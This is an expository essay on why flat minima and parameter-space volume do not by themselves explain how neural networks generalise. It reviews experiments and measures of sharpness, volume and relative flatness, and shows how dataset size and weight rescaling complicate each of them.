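# Why flat minima alone do not explain generalisation

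## The explanation by flat minima, and what it leaves out

The flat minima explanation of why neural networks generalise to new data combines two claims. The first is that training tends to end at parameter settings that can change considerably without raising the loss much, because such settings take up more of the parameter space. The second is that networks with these settings do well on new data.

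A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers in it. These are its parameters, and most of them are weights, which fix how strongly one unit of the network acts on another. Training adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs match a set of examples. For an image classifier the examples are pictures with labels, and training lowers a quantity called the training loss, usually

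$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} -\log p_\theta(x,y).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $D$ for the training set, and $p_\theta(x,y)$ for the probability that the network assigns to label $y$ for picture $x$. The loss is near zero when the network gives almost all the probability to the right label on every example. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps, each in the direction that reduces it fastest. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates that direction from a small batch of examples at each step.

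The formula doesn't involve any pictures outside $D$. To test a network on such pictures, practitioners hold back a test set and measure the network's test accuracy, which is the share of the set it classifies correctly after training. A network generalises well if its performance on the training examples carries over to new examples from the same source.

The loss landscape is the training loss as a function of all the parameters, for a fixed dataset. With two parameters it would be a surface with hills and valleys, but real networks have thousands to billions of parameters. Here, a minimum means a parameter setting with near-zero training loss, together with the low-loss region around it. A minimum is flat if the parameters can change a lot before the loss rises, and sharp if they cannot.

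### Networks that can fit anything

Many networks have more parameters than training examples, and by the standards of classical statistics they should fail on new data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes the classical guarantee, which concerns the whole class of models from which training chooses. If that class has limited capacity (roughly, limited power to fit arbitrary labels), error on the training set is a fair guide to error on new data, but there is no such guarantee for a class that can fit anything.

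Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how far neural networks are from meeting this condition. They replaced every training label in CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. An Inception network with about 1.65 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, which is chance level. When trained on the true labels with the same settings, the network also reached 100% on the training set, but its test accuracy was 85.75%. On ImageNet, which has over a million pictures in a thousand classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

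Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the random labels show gradient descent is not limited to a small, simple part of what the network can represent. If it were, training would have failed to fit the noise, and training error would have remained. The usual devices against overfitting do not account for the result either, since the network reached 85.75% test accuracy without them. Adding random cropping of the pictures and a penalty on large weights raised this to 89.05%.

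Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of this is special to neural networks. He fits a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. The polynomial can match pure noise exactly, but when the data have a simple pattern, it relies on the low-order terms and recovers the pattern. On his view, flexibility does no harm as long as something favours the better solutions among those that fit. That seems right, and it makes the puzzle more precise. A large network has a vast number of interpolating solutions, which are parameter settings that fit every training example, and the puzzle is what favours the ones that generalise.

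Some minima fit the training data but generalise badly. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, produced such minima on purpose by training a network on photographs of house numbers while also rewarding wrong answers on extra photographs of the same kind. The resulting poisoned minimum fit the original training set perfectly, but the network's test accuracy was 28.2%. Ordinary training of the same network from the same starting weights could have ended at a similar minimum, but it reached one with 97.1% test accuracy.

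### Two hypotheses

The flat minima hypothesis is the claim that flatter minima generalise better. It concerns how a minimum performs, however one came by it.

The volume hypothesis is that training finds the solutions that fill the most parameter space. The space a solution fills is measured by its minimum volume, the size of the region of parameter space around a minimum where the training loss stays below a chosen threshold. If training resembles a search that stops at the first low-loss region it enters, then, other things being equal, it is a million times as likely to stop in one region as in another with a millionth of the volume.

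A flat minimum extends further in parameter space than a sharp one. If training goes to the largest minima, and the flattest minima generalise best, then training should find solutions that generalise well, even if gradient descent has no special property that favours them. On this account, training does not reach poisoned minima because they are too small.

The term "volume hypothesis" is used in different ways, which can hide which claim is being made. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) include generalisation in the hypothesis itself, which becomes the claim that, among the parameter settings with zero training error, those that generalise well fill a large volume. They also doubt that volume in this sense can be a basic explanation, because whether a solution generalises depends on data outside the training set. Separating the claim that training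 favours large, flat minima from the claim that such minima generalise well avoids this difficulty and allows each to be tested separately. Training might favour large minima that generalise badly, or miss flat minima that generalise very well.

### Why flatness might help

The older of two classical arguments is about description length. In *Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) observed that the weights at a sharp minimum must be specified to high precision, while many weights at a flat minimum can be specified roughly, which takes fewer bits. The minimum description length principle prefers the hypothesis that allows the shortest account of the data, so it favours the flat minimum.

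They made the idea exact by drawing a box around a setting of the network's $L$ weights. The box's half-width along the axis of weight $w_{ij}$ is the tolerance $\Delta w_{ij}$, the amount by which that weight may move while the network's outputs stay almost the same. The volume of the box is $2^L\prod \Delta w_{ij}$, and the number of bits needed for the weights is, up to a constant, $-\sum \log_2 \Delta w_{ij}$. To see why, suppose a sender has to transmit one weight. The sender starts with the interval of possible values, cuts it in half, writes a 1 or a 0 for the half that contains the weight, and repeats until the remaining interval lies inside the tolerance. Doubling the tolerance saves one cut, and so one bit, which means that doubling every tolerance in a network with a million weights saves a million bits.

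Hochreiter and Schmidhuber turned this into a training method that searches for large boxes and tried it on small problems. In one, the network had to learn from 200 noisy points whether a point's horizontal coordinate was above zero. Because of the noise, no method could get below 9.27% error. Ten ordinary networks ended 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points above that minimum. Ten networks trained for flatness from the same starting weights ended within 0.25 points of it, and in each of them only one hidden unit still affected the output.

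Why should a short description mean good performance on new data? Wilson answers with a theorem that is much older than deep learning. Before looking at the data, give every possible model $h$ a weight $P(h)$, with the weights summing to at most one. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $n$ training examples,

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(h)} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}},$$

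where $\hat R(h)$ is the error rate on the training set and $R(h)$ the expected error rate on new data. A model that takes $K$ bits to describe can have a weight of about $2^{-K}$, so fewer bits give a lower ceiling on its error.

Sterkenburg and colleagues are not convinced that this settles the matter. The length of a description depends on the code used to write it, and a code that shortens the descriptions of some models lengthens those of others. The bound holds for any choice of weights, but it is low only if the models that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen code, which is an assumption about the data. The argument is also limited because flatness leads to a short description but is not required for one. A network might compute a simple formula with weights that have to be exact.

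The other classical argument is about decision boundaries, the surfaces in the space of inputs where a classifier's answer switches from one label to another. Changing the parameters a little moves the boundary a little. Huang and colleagues explain that at a flat minimum the training points keep their labels when this happens, so the boundary must lie well away from them, while at a sharp minimum it passes close to many of them. They drew the boundaries for a two-dimensional problem with two interleaved spirals. The ordinary network had a wide strip between the classes. In the poisoned one, training points sat on small islands of their own label or at the tips of narrow peninsulas, so a new point just beside a training point could easily be misclassified.

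A wide margin helps only if the true boundary leaves room for one. Huang and colleagues also set a problem in which two rings of points, one of each class, lay very close together. A circle between the rings would have been correct, but it would have been a sharp solution because it passed near every point on both. SGD found the circle when the rings were far apart. When they were close together, it instead found boundaries that isolated individual points of one class and stayed away from the more numerous points of the other.

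### From width to volume

Even a small difference in width between flat and sharp minima can affect where training ends, because the chance of entering a region at random depends on its volume, and widths multiply across directions. A minimum twice as wide in each of $N$ directions has $2^N$ times the volume. With two parameters that is a factor of four, but for the Inception network, with 1.65 million parameters, it is a number with almost half a million digits. A minimum only 10% wider in each of a thousand directions has more than $10^{41}$ times the volume.

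Doubling the width of a minimum in each of $N$ directions saves $N$ bits and multiplies the volume by $2^N$, so the number of bits saved is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the volume grows. This connects the volume hypothesis with the description-length argument. Wilson also infers that flat solutions fill a greater share of the space of solutions as a network gains parameters, which would help to explain why larger networks often generalise better.

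If one minimum is wider than another in every direction, it also has more volume. Real minima are wide in some directions and narrow in others, so the comparison depends on how we combine those widths. Many sharp minima may also take up more volume together than a single large, flat one.

### The missing dataset

Everything so far assumes a particular dataset. The loss is an average over that dataset's examples, so the loss landscape depends on them, as do the flatness and volume of every minimum. With different examples, the same parameter setting may be a flat minimum, a sharp one, or not a minimum at all.

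How flat a minimum looks depends on the training inputs, even under the original definition. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber defined the box of weights around a minimum by the network's outputs on all possible inputs. Nobody can check all possible inputs, so their method uses the training inputs instead. Many changes to the weights leave the outputs on those inputs almost the same but alter the outputs elsewhere. With fewer training inputs, more of these changes go undetected, and a minimum can look flatter without being robust across all inputs. The margin argument has the same weakness, because a boundary can stay far from a handful of training points and still be in the wrong place.

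The theorem that Wilson cites does account for the amount of data, which appears as the $n$ under the square root. For a model that fits its training set perfectly and takes 10,000 bits to describe, with $\delta$ set to 0.05, the theorem limits the expected error to at most about 26% if there are 50,000 training examples. With 500 examples the limit is 263%, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 100% anyway. The informal explanation keeps the preference for short descriptions but leaves out $n$. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber were more careful. They separated the error due to specialising too much on the training set, which flatness is meant to reduce, from the error that arises because the training set holds too little information about the rest of the data. They wrote that nothing can be done about the second kind.

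Without the $n$, the two hypotheses imply good generalisation from a training set of any size, which is false. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025), a simple network trained on all 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, reached a test accuracy of 97.7%. The same design trained on 60 images reached 67.5%.

Weakening the flat minima hypothesis to a comparative claim, that flatter minima generalise better than sharper ones but perhaps not well, does not remove the difficulty. The network trained on 60,000 images also fits the 60 images, so both networks are minima of the loss landscape computed from those 60 alone, and the one trained on more data generalises far better. If it is the flatter and larger minimum, then training on 60 images found a smaller minimum although a larger one existed, contrary to the volume hypothesis. If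 it is the sharper minimum, then the sharper minimum generalises better, contrary to the flat minima hypothesis. One of the two hypotheses must therefore fail on small datasets, unless a great many small minima together have more volume than the large one.

In a November 2025 preprint, Fan and colleagues argued that the flatness link is the one that fails. On their account, training does favour the large minima in any given landscape, but those minima generalise poorly when the dataset is small. The volume link may also be unsound for small datasets. Pakman and colleagues, using training sets of 30 to 600 images, found that gradient descent's advantage over randomly drawn interpolating solutions was generally greatest when data were scarcest. Volume alone therefore explains least about trained networks when data are scarce, which is also when the flatness link is in doubt.

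## How flatness and volume are measured

Most measures of flatness start from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. At a minimum the loss has no slope in any direction, so a small change $\delta$ in the parameters raises it by about

$$L(\theta+\delta)-L(\theta)\approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta .$$

Each eigenvector of $H$ is a direction in parameter space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. A step of length 0.1 along an eigenvector raises the loss by 0.01 if the eigenvalue is 2, and by 0.5 if it is 100.

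The Hessian of a network with a million parameters has a million eigenvalues, which researchers usually reduce to one number. The largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the steepest direction. The trace, the sum of the eigenvalues, is proportional to the average curvature over all directions. Adding random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every parameter raises the loss on average by about $\tfrac12\sigma^2$ times the trace. $\epsilon$-sharpness is based on the highest loss within a distance $\epsilon$ of the minimum, and for small $\epsilon$ it depends only on the largest eigenvalue.

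If the loss is quadratic, the region below a threshold $t$ is an ellipsoid with half-width $\sqrt{2t/\lambda_i}$ along the direction with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, so its volume depends on the product of the eigenvalues, whereas the trace is their sum. In two dimensions, a minimum with curvatures of 50 and 0.02 has the same area as one with curvatures of 1 and 1, but its trace is about 25 times as large. Ranking minima by trace therefore need not give the same order as ranking them by volume.

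### One function, many curvatures

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised a more basic objection: the Hessian can change a great deal while the network's outputs stay exactly the same. The smallest example is a "network" with two weights, $f(x)=w_2w_1x$, and the loss $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$. Every pair of weights whose product is 1 fits perfectly, and at any such pair the Hessian is

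$$H=\begin{pmatrix} w_2^2 & 1\\ 1 & w_1^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The Hessian's eigenvalues are 0 and $w_1^2+w_2^2$. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve of perfect solutions. The other eigenvalue, which equals the trace, is 2 at $(1,1)$ and 100.01 at $(10,0.1)$. Yet both pairs compute $f(x)=x$, so they have the same error on any test set. The minimum at $(10,0.1)$ is sharper because the network multiplies any error in $w_2$ by 10. Raising $w_2$ by 0.01 increases the loss by 0.00005 at $(1,1)$ and by 0.005 at $(10,0.1)$.

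The same thing happens in full-sized networks with rectified linear units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying the weights into such units by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies their outputs by $\alpha$, and dividing the next layer's weights by $\alpha$ cancels the effect. Dinh and colleagues proved that, starting from any minimum with a non-zero Hessian, a suitable $\alpha$ makes the largest eigenvalue, and with it the trace, arbitrarily large. Setting aside the very largest eigenvalues as outliers doesn't help much, because rescaling several layers of a deep network together can enlarge many eigenvalues at once. Rescaling also affects $\epsilon$-sharpness. If it shrinks one layer's weights to a total length of $\epsilon$, then a point where that whole layer is zero lies within distance $\epsilon$, and there the network gives the same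 output for every input.

So for every flat minimum that generalises well there is a sharp one that generalises equally well, although training may never end at the sharp one. Two networks that start from the same kind of random weights and go through the same training will usually have layers of similar scale, so a difference in curvature between them may still be related to how well they generalise. Dinh and colleagues noted that, among minima found by standard training, those that generalised well had tended to be flatter. But their proof shows that curvature depends on both the function the network computes and how the weights represent that function.

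Volume has a different problem, which is that the connected low-loss region around every minimum has infinite volume, so all minima are equally flat by that definition. To show this, one can take a small box of low-loss settings around a minimum and two neighbouring layers with $n_1$ and $n_2$ weights. Multiplying the first layer's weights by $\alpha$ and dividing the second's by $\alpha$ changes the volume of the box by a factor of $\alpha^{\,n_1-n_2}$. If the layers differ in size, some choice of $\alpha$ makes the box as large as one likes. If they have the same size, the volume stays the same, but large enough steps in $\alpha$ produce an endless series of non-overlapping boxes, all connected by a path of low loss.

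### Estimating volume with random directions

Experiments therefore measure only the part of the region around the trained parameters. Huang and colleagues used a Monte Carlo method for this, meaning one that relies on random samples, and Fan and colleagues adopted it:

1. Draw a random number from a normal distribution for each of the network's $n$ parameters. Together these numbers give a direction.
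2. Multiply each number by the filter norm, the overall length of the group of weights to which the parameter belongs. The group is a filter in a convolutional network (a small grid of weights that slides across the image) and a layer in a fully connected one.
3. Move the parameters away from the minimum in this direction, computing the training loss at each step, until it crosses the chosen threshold.
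4. Record the distance travelled, $r$.
5. Repeat for $K$ directions, average $r^n$, and multiply by the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions:

$$V\approx V_{\text{ball},n}\cdot\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K} r_i^{\,n}.$$

The second step, filter normalisation, corrects for rescaling. At $(10,0.1)$ in the two-weight example, it turns a random direction $(p_1,p_2)$ into $(10p_1,\,0.1p_2)$. After a step of size $c$, the product of the weights is $(1+cp_1)(1+cp_2)$, as it would be at $(1,1)$, so the loss crosses the threshold at the same $c$. If each random number were instead scaled by its own weight, a weight of exactly zero would never move, and a direction made up only of such weights would seem to extend indefinitely without raising the loss.

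The exponent is $n$ because widths multiply across directions. In 1,000 dimensions, a minimum with a radius of 1.0 in every direction has about $10^{46}$ times the volume of one with a radius of 0.9. Fan and colleagues' network for MNIST has about 235,000 parameters, so a 1% difference in radius changes the volume by about a thousand orders of magnitude. Such experiments therefore report logarithms of volumes and compare only networks of the same design.

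Their experiments use small networks, most of them fully connected. The MNIST network has two hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, and the CIFAR10 network has layers of 512 and 256. They repeated the MNIST and CIFAR10 measurements with convolutional networks. The other main tasks are two interleaved spirals ("swiss roll") and arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers start again from 0 after 96. They trained the networks with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter and gradually shrinks the weights, and repeated the training with different starting weights and different random subsets of the data. The volume of a minimum is the volume of the region where the training loss stays below 0.1, or below 0.01 for modular arithmetic, where losses are much smaller. Each estimate used 500 directions and required 50,000 passes over the dataset, or 100 loss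 measurements per direction.

### How far to trust the estimate

The method searches along straight lines from the minimum, so it measures only the part of the connected low-loss region that those lines can reach without leaving it. This part is smaller than the whole region, which may be infinite. Fan and colleagues reply that a local measure may be more useful anyway, because networks far apart in the same low-loss region can perform very differently on test data.

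The exponent also lets a single direction dominate the average, so a small minimum can look large if one random direction happens to line up with a rare flat one. In a sample of 500 directions in 1,000 dimensions, with a radius of 0.9 in 499 of them and 1.0 in the last, the last direction accounts for almost all of the average. A second minimum with a radius of 0.95 in all 500 directions would have an estimated volume about $10^{19}$ times smaller, although it is wider in 499 of them. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is effectively the largest radius raised to the power $n$.

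The usual error goes the other way, however. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, showed that the estimate is correct on average but almost always far too small, by millions of orders of magnitude in large networks. The average comes out right only because of very long directions that are too rare to turn up in any practical sample. For an ellipsoid with half-widths $R_i$ in many dimensions, a random direction meets the boundary at a distance $r$ given by

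$$\frac{1}{r^2}\approx \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{R_i^2},$$

which depends mostly on the narrow directions. The true volume depends on the product of all the half-widths.

This error can even reverse a comparison. In 1,000 dimensions, suppose one region is a ball of radius 1 and another is an ellipsoid with a half-width of 4 in 500 directions and 0.5 in the other 500. The ellipsoid has $2^{500}$, or about $10^{150}$, times the volume of the ball. But the distance from its centre to its boundary in a typical random direction is 0.70, so an estimate from 500 random directions would make it look more than $10^{100}$ times smaller than the ball.

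Fan and colleagues defend their measurements mainly by arguing that their minima differ in size by more than the measurement error. They found the same trends with 50 directions as with 500, and with thresholds ten times lower. They report that on CIFAR10 and modular arithmetic, the distributions of radii clearly show which minimum is larger. They are less sure about the swiss roll, where the choice of threshold can change the order. Some of their networks with different starting weights also had identical measured volumes, probably because the steps along each direction were too coarse to separate them.

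These checks make random noise an unlikely explanation of the image results. They do not rule out a reversal like the one in the ellipsoid example, because samples of 50 and 500 directions would both miss the same rare, long ones. Larger radii in nearly every direction tried are good evidence that one minimum is flatter than another in the ordinary sense, meaning its parameters can move further before the loss rises. They are weaker evidence that the minimum has more volume.

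The average of $r^n$ equals the volume only if all directions are equally likely, and filter normalisation makes some more likely than others. Fan and colleagues' formula does not correct for this, so their figure is better read as a score for comparing similar networks than as a literal volume. When they left out the filter norms on MNIST, the results varied more but the trends were the same.

They also give a reason to think that rescaling affects volume less than it affects curvature. In the two-weight example, they calculated the area of the part of the region $1-s < w_1w_2 < 1+s$ that straight lines from $(b,1/b)$ can reach, and found that it does not depend on $b$. At $b=3$, this part is a stretched version of the one at $b=1$, with the same area. The result also follows geometrically, because multiplying $w_1$ by $b$ and dividing $w_2$ by $b$ keeps straight lines straight and preserves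 area, since it stretches one axis by the same factor as it squeezes the other.

The result holds for two parameters, and Fan and colleagues say they do not know whether it extends further. The factor $\alpha^{\,n_1-n_2}$ from Dinh and colleagues suggests that in general it does not, because the cancellation needs two layers of equal size. In the MNIST network, the first layer has about 168,000 more parameters than the second has weights. Doubling the values of the first layer's parameters and halving those of the second layer's weights would leave the network's outputs unchanged but multiply its literal volume by a number with more than 50,000 digits.

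### A better volume estimate

One of Scherlis and Belrose's two changes to the estimator was to replace ordinary volume with a Gaussian measure, because they had found that real regions extend without limit and so have infinite volume. In one collection of handwritten digits, for instance, several pixels are never used, so the weights attached to them can take any value. Networks usually start training from weights drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution, and the Gaussian measure of a region is the probability that such a draw lands in it, which can't exceed 1. However, a wide region far from the typical starting weights now has a small measure, and rescaling a network's layers can move the network into such a region.

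To find the long directions, they use importance sampling, which draws important cases more often and then corrects for the oversampling. They multiply each random direction $u$ by a matrix $P$ that tilts it towards the flatter directions. They then walk along $v=Pu$ as before and divide the resulting $r^n$ by $|v|^n$. $P$ has determinant 1, so it preserves volume and the estimate remains correct on average. If the region were an exact ellipsoid and $P$ matched its shape, every direction would give the true volume.

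Two choices of $P$ can be compared without knowing the true volume, because the larger estimate is almost certainly the more accurate. Scherlis and Belrose point out that the estimate is never negative and is correct on average, so the chance that it exceeds the true volume by a factor of $k$ or more is at most $1/k$. An overestimate by a hundred orders of magnitude therefore has a probability of at most $10^{-100}$, while underestimates of that size are routine.

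They compared several choices of $P$ on a network with 4,810 parameters. To their surprise, a matrix built from the full Hessian hardly improved on the plain method. The diagonal of the Hessian alone did much better, and so did running averages of squared gradients, which the Adam optimiser already keeps during training. On an image network with 3.4 million parameters, the improved estimates were several standard deviations above most of the plain ones, so drawing more directions would not have closed the gap. A single outlier among the plain samples determined the whole plain estimate for that network.

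Scherlis and Belrose mostly measured the region of parameter settings at which the network's output probabilities stay, on average, within 0.01 nats of the original ones. (A nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits.) This region differs from the one that defines minimum volume, and measuring it requires inputs but no labels. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimated the chance that random starting weights fall in this region at one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$, and the volume shrank as training went on. They say it is still unclear how accurate such estimates are. The estimates depend on the chosen inputs, just as minimum volume depends on the training set.

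### Relative flatness

Curvature can also be corrected for rescaling directly. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, multiply it by the size of the weights. They pick one layer and write the network as $f(x)=g(\mathbf w\,\phi(x))$. Here $\phi(x)$ stands for the $m$ features that the earlier layers compute from the input, $\mathbf w$ for the layer's weight matrix, and $g$ for everything after it. Each row $\mathbf w_s$ holds the weights into one unit. Relative flatness is

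$$\kappa(\mathbf w)=\sum_{s,s'}\langle \mathbf w_s,\mathbf w_{s'}\rangle\,\operatorname{Tr}(H_{s,s'}),$$

where $H_{s,s'}$ is the block of the Hessian for rows $s$ and $s'$, and the angle brackets denote the scalar product. Despite the name, a low value means a flat minimum. In the two-weight example, with $w_2$ as the chosen layer, $\kappa$ is $w_2^2$ times the curvature $w_1^2$. That gives $1\times1=1$ at $(1,1)$ and $0.01\times100=1$ at $(10,0.1)$.

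The formula follows from an identity. If a matrix $A$ changes the features from $\phi$ to $\phi+A\phi$, the layer's output is the same as if the features had stayed put and the weights had changed from $\mathbf w$ to $\mathbf w+\mathbf wA$:

$$\mathbf w(\phi+A\phi)=(\mathbf w+\mathbf wA)\,\phi .$$

So a proportional change in the weights gives the same loss as a proportional change in the features. Petzka and colleagues take $A$ to be a random rotation or reflection multiplied by a small number $\delta$. The loss then rises by about $\tfrac{\delta^2}{2m}\kappa$ on average. A low $\kappa$ means the network gives nearly the same answers when the features of its training examples shift by a small fraction of their size.

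Whether this helps on new data depends on labels staying the same when features shift a little, and on the training examples being representative, meaning that small neighbourhoods around them account for new data. Petzka and colleagues split the generalisation gap, the difference between expected loss on new data and training loss, into a representativeness part and a part for robustness to feature shifts. Relative flatness controls only the robustness part. The representativeness part depends partly on the amount of data and can stay large however low $\kappa$ is.

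Their general bound on the gap makes the same separation, but it is very conservative. It shrinks as $|S|^{-2/(4+m)}$, where $|S|$ is the number of training examples and $m$ is the number of features in the layer. With 100 features, doubling the training set lowers the bound by little more than 1%. Petzka and colleagues expect the real effect of unrepresentative data to be much smaller than this worst case.

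A measure needs more than invariance to rescaling to be useful. Petzka and colleagues compared five measures across 110 minima of a small convolutional network on CIFAR10. Relative flatness had the strongest correlation with the generalisation gap and the Fisher–Rao norm had the weakest, although these are the only two of the five that rescaling leaves unchanged. Relative flatness also covers only one layer at a time, and rescaling individual features can still change it unless one first standardises them by their variance across the training set.

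### Shortcuts for relative flatness

Computing blocks of the Hessian is expensive in a large network, so researchers often use only the last layer, where the formula simplifies. Let $h$ be the features that reach this layer for one training example, $W$ the layer's weights with one row per class, and $p$ the list of class probabilities that the network assigns. With the usual loss, relative flatness for that example is

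$$\kappa=\|h\|^2\,\operatorname{Tr}(W^\top P\,W),\qquad P=\operatorname{Diag}(p)-pp^\top .$$

The trace here is the variance of the rows of $W$ when one picks a class at random with probabilities $p$. A common shortcut replaces it with an upper bound that needs only the total size of the weights:

$$B=\|W\|^2\,\|h\|^2\,(1-\|p\|^2).$$

*Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova et al., 2025) used this bound to track relative flatness during grokking, the late rise in test accuracy after a network has fitted its training data.

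Opazo (September 2026) showed in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* that the bound $B$ brings back the problem relative flatness was meant to solve. Adding the same vector to every row of $W$ shifts all the class scores equally. This leaves the probabilities and the exact $\kappa$ unchanged, but $B$ can grow without limit. With one feature of size 1 and two classes, weights of $1$ and $-1$ give $\kappa=B=0.42$. Weights of $11$ and $9$ give the same probabilities and the same $\kappa$, but $B$ is 42.4.

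Opazo corrects for this by subtracting the average row from every row before computing the bound. In five ordinary image networks, the uncorrected bound started 10 to 12% above the corrected one, and the difference shrank during training. Ordinary training therefore seems to cause only modest errors of this kind, at least in the networks Opazo examined. But setting one class's row to zero, a standard convention in statistics, doubles the bound on average.

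Even after the repair, the bound was 103 to 108 times the exact value in ten small Transformers trained on modular addition. A constant factor would not change how networks rank, and this one was nearly constant. But all ten networks had the same design and had finished training, so the factor may vary between designs or during training.

Training on the bound is riskier than only measuring it. Opazo took 45 pairs of networks with identical outputs, in which one member's rows had been shifted to make its bound 100 times larger, a deliberately extreme change. After each network took one training step that included the bound, the outputs no longer matched in any pair. In the five pairs of image networks trained from end to end, the largest difference in a class probability was at least 0.99. When the pairs were trained with the repaired bound instead, their outputs still matched almost to the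 limit of numerical precision.

Exact values are sometimes cheap enough to make the bound unnecessary. Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, derived an exact formula for convolutional networks that average their final feature maps over the whole image before classifying it. For one example, the trace of the Hessian for the last layer is

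$$\operatorname{Tr}(H)=\|\bar\phi\|^2\sum_j p_j(1-p_j),$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the averaged input to that layer. It needs only quantities that the network computes anyway when it classifies a picture. Taleghani and colleagues built an exact version of relative flatness on this result.

The sum in their formula equals the factor $1-\|p\|^2$ in the bound, and it measures how unsure the network is about its training examples. With two classes, the factor is 0.18 when the network gives the right label a probability of 0.9, and 0.002 when it gives 0.999. As the network becomes more confident on its training set, the factor shrinks, which brings last-layer curvature closer to zero. A network that has memorised 60 images with great confidence can therefore look very flat in its last layer, however badly it classifies other images.

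## Flatness and generalisation when the dataset is fixed

The best support for the flat minima hypothesis comes from experiments that train every network on the same dataset and vary only the training procedure. All the networks then share one loss landscape, so differences in data cannot explain why one minimum is flatter than another.

The best-known experiments of this kind vary the batch size, the number of examples SGD uses to estimate each step. Large batches often lead to lower test accuracy, and Keskar, Mudigere and colleagues, in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2017), found that this drop accompanies sharper minima. The usual explanation is that small batches give noisier estimates, and the noise drives the parameters out of narrow minima and into wide ones. Fan and colleagues measured the volumes of minima. They trained networks on a fixed number of MNIST images with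 a range of batch sizes, and repeated this for ten choices of starting weights and training subset. They also found that larger batches led to minima with smaller volumes and to lower test accuracy.

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2020) trained a large set of networks on CIFAR10 and on photographs of house numbers, varying many training settings, and found a strong correlation between sharpness and generalisation. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) objected in *In search of robust measures of generalization* that this way of scoring measures can hide the settings in which a measure fails. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) add that such studies usually vary settings like the batch size and the momentum (how much of the earlier steps carries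 over into the next one), which mostly change the amount of noise in SGD. Comparing a large set of networks may therefore amount to comparing more noise with less many times over.

Fan and colleagues tested the link with the training settings fixed too, changing only the random starting weights. They trained 50 networks on each of four training sets: 1,000 and 11,000 images from MNIST, and 50 and 800 points from the swiss roll. The relationship between volume and test accuracy was noisy, and it depended on the problem and the size of the training set. It seemed strong for 11,000 MNIST images, and it was generally stronger where the networks differed more in both volume and accuracy. Fan and colleagues suggest that flatness matters most when the training set is large enough for its loss landscape to resemble the one that unlimited data would give, but small enough that some networks still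 do better than others. This is a conjecture based on only four training sets. If it is right, flatness is more useful at some training set sizes than at others, even for comparing networks trained on the same data.

### Larger networks and pretrained ones

Most of this evidence came from small image datasets. Andriushchenko and colleagues looked for the same link in larger networks, using a measure that rescaling the layers does not change. Their adaptive sharpness is the largest rise in training loss when each weight may move by at most a fixed fraction $\rho$ of its own size:

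$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le \rho|w_i|} L_B(w+\delta)-L_B(w),$$

averaged over batches $B$ of 256 training examples. In most of their tests $\rho$ was 0.002, so no weight could change by more than 0.2%.

The measure still has a weakness, because a network that already fits every example can lower both its loss and its sharpness towards zero just by enlarging its output scores. The researchers therefore computed the measure twice, once on the raw scores and once after rescaling them to a standard size. They compared only networks of the same design, trained on the same data, and always measured sharpness on the same unaltered training examples.

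They tested whether sharpness correlates strongly with test error or, failing that, whether the flattest networks all generalise well even if some sharp ones do too. To measure correlation, they compared every pair of networks and counted how often the flatter one had the lower test error. Kendall's $\tau$, computed from this count, is 1 if the flatter network had the lower error in every pair, 0 if it did in half of them, and −1 if it did in none.

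One test measured sharpness in 56 vision transformers (networks that treat an image as a sequence of patches) trained on ImageNet with different settings, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. Sharpness measured on standardised scores separated the networks trained with randomly disabled units or layers from the rest, but these two groups did not correspond to low and high test error. When sharpness was measured on raw scores, the flattest networks tended to have the highest test error.

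Sharpness also failed to identify the best ImageNet classifiers among 72 based on CLIP, a model pretrained on a far larger collection of images. On three collections of unusual images, one of them made up of sketches, the flatter classifiers did consistently worse. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute this to the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. High learning rates were associated with flatter minima, but they also overwrote more of what CLIP had learned in pretraining. As in the batch-size experiments, flatness was a by-product of a training setting, but here the setting hurt performance instead of helping it.

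They also examined 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. The correlation between flatness and generalisation was never above 0.04, although the copies' error rates on one test set ranged from 45% to 95%.

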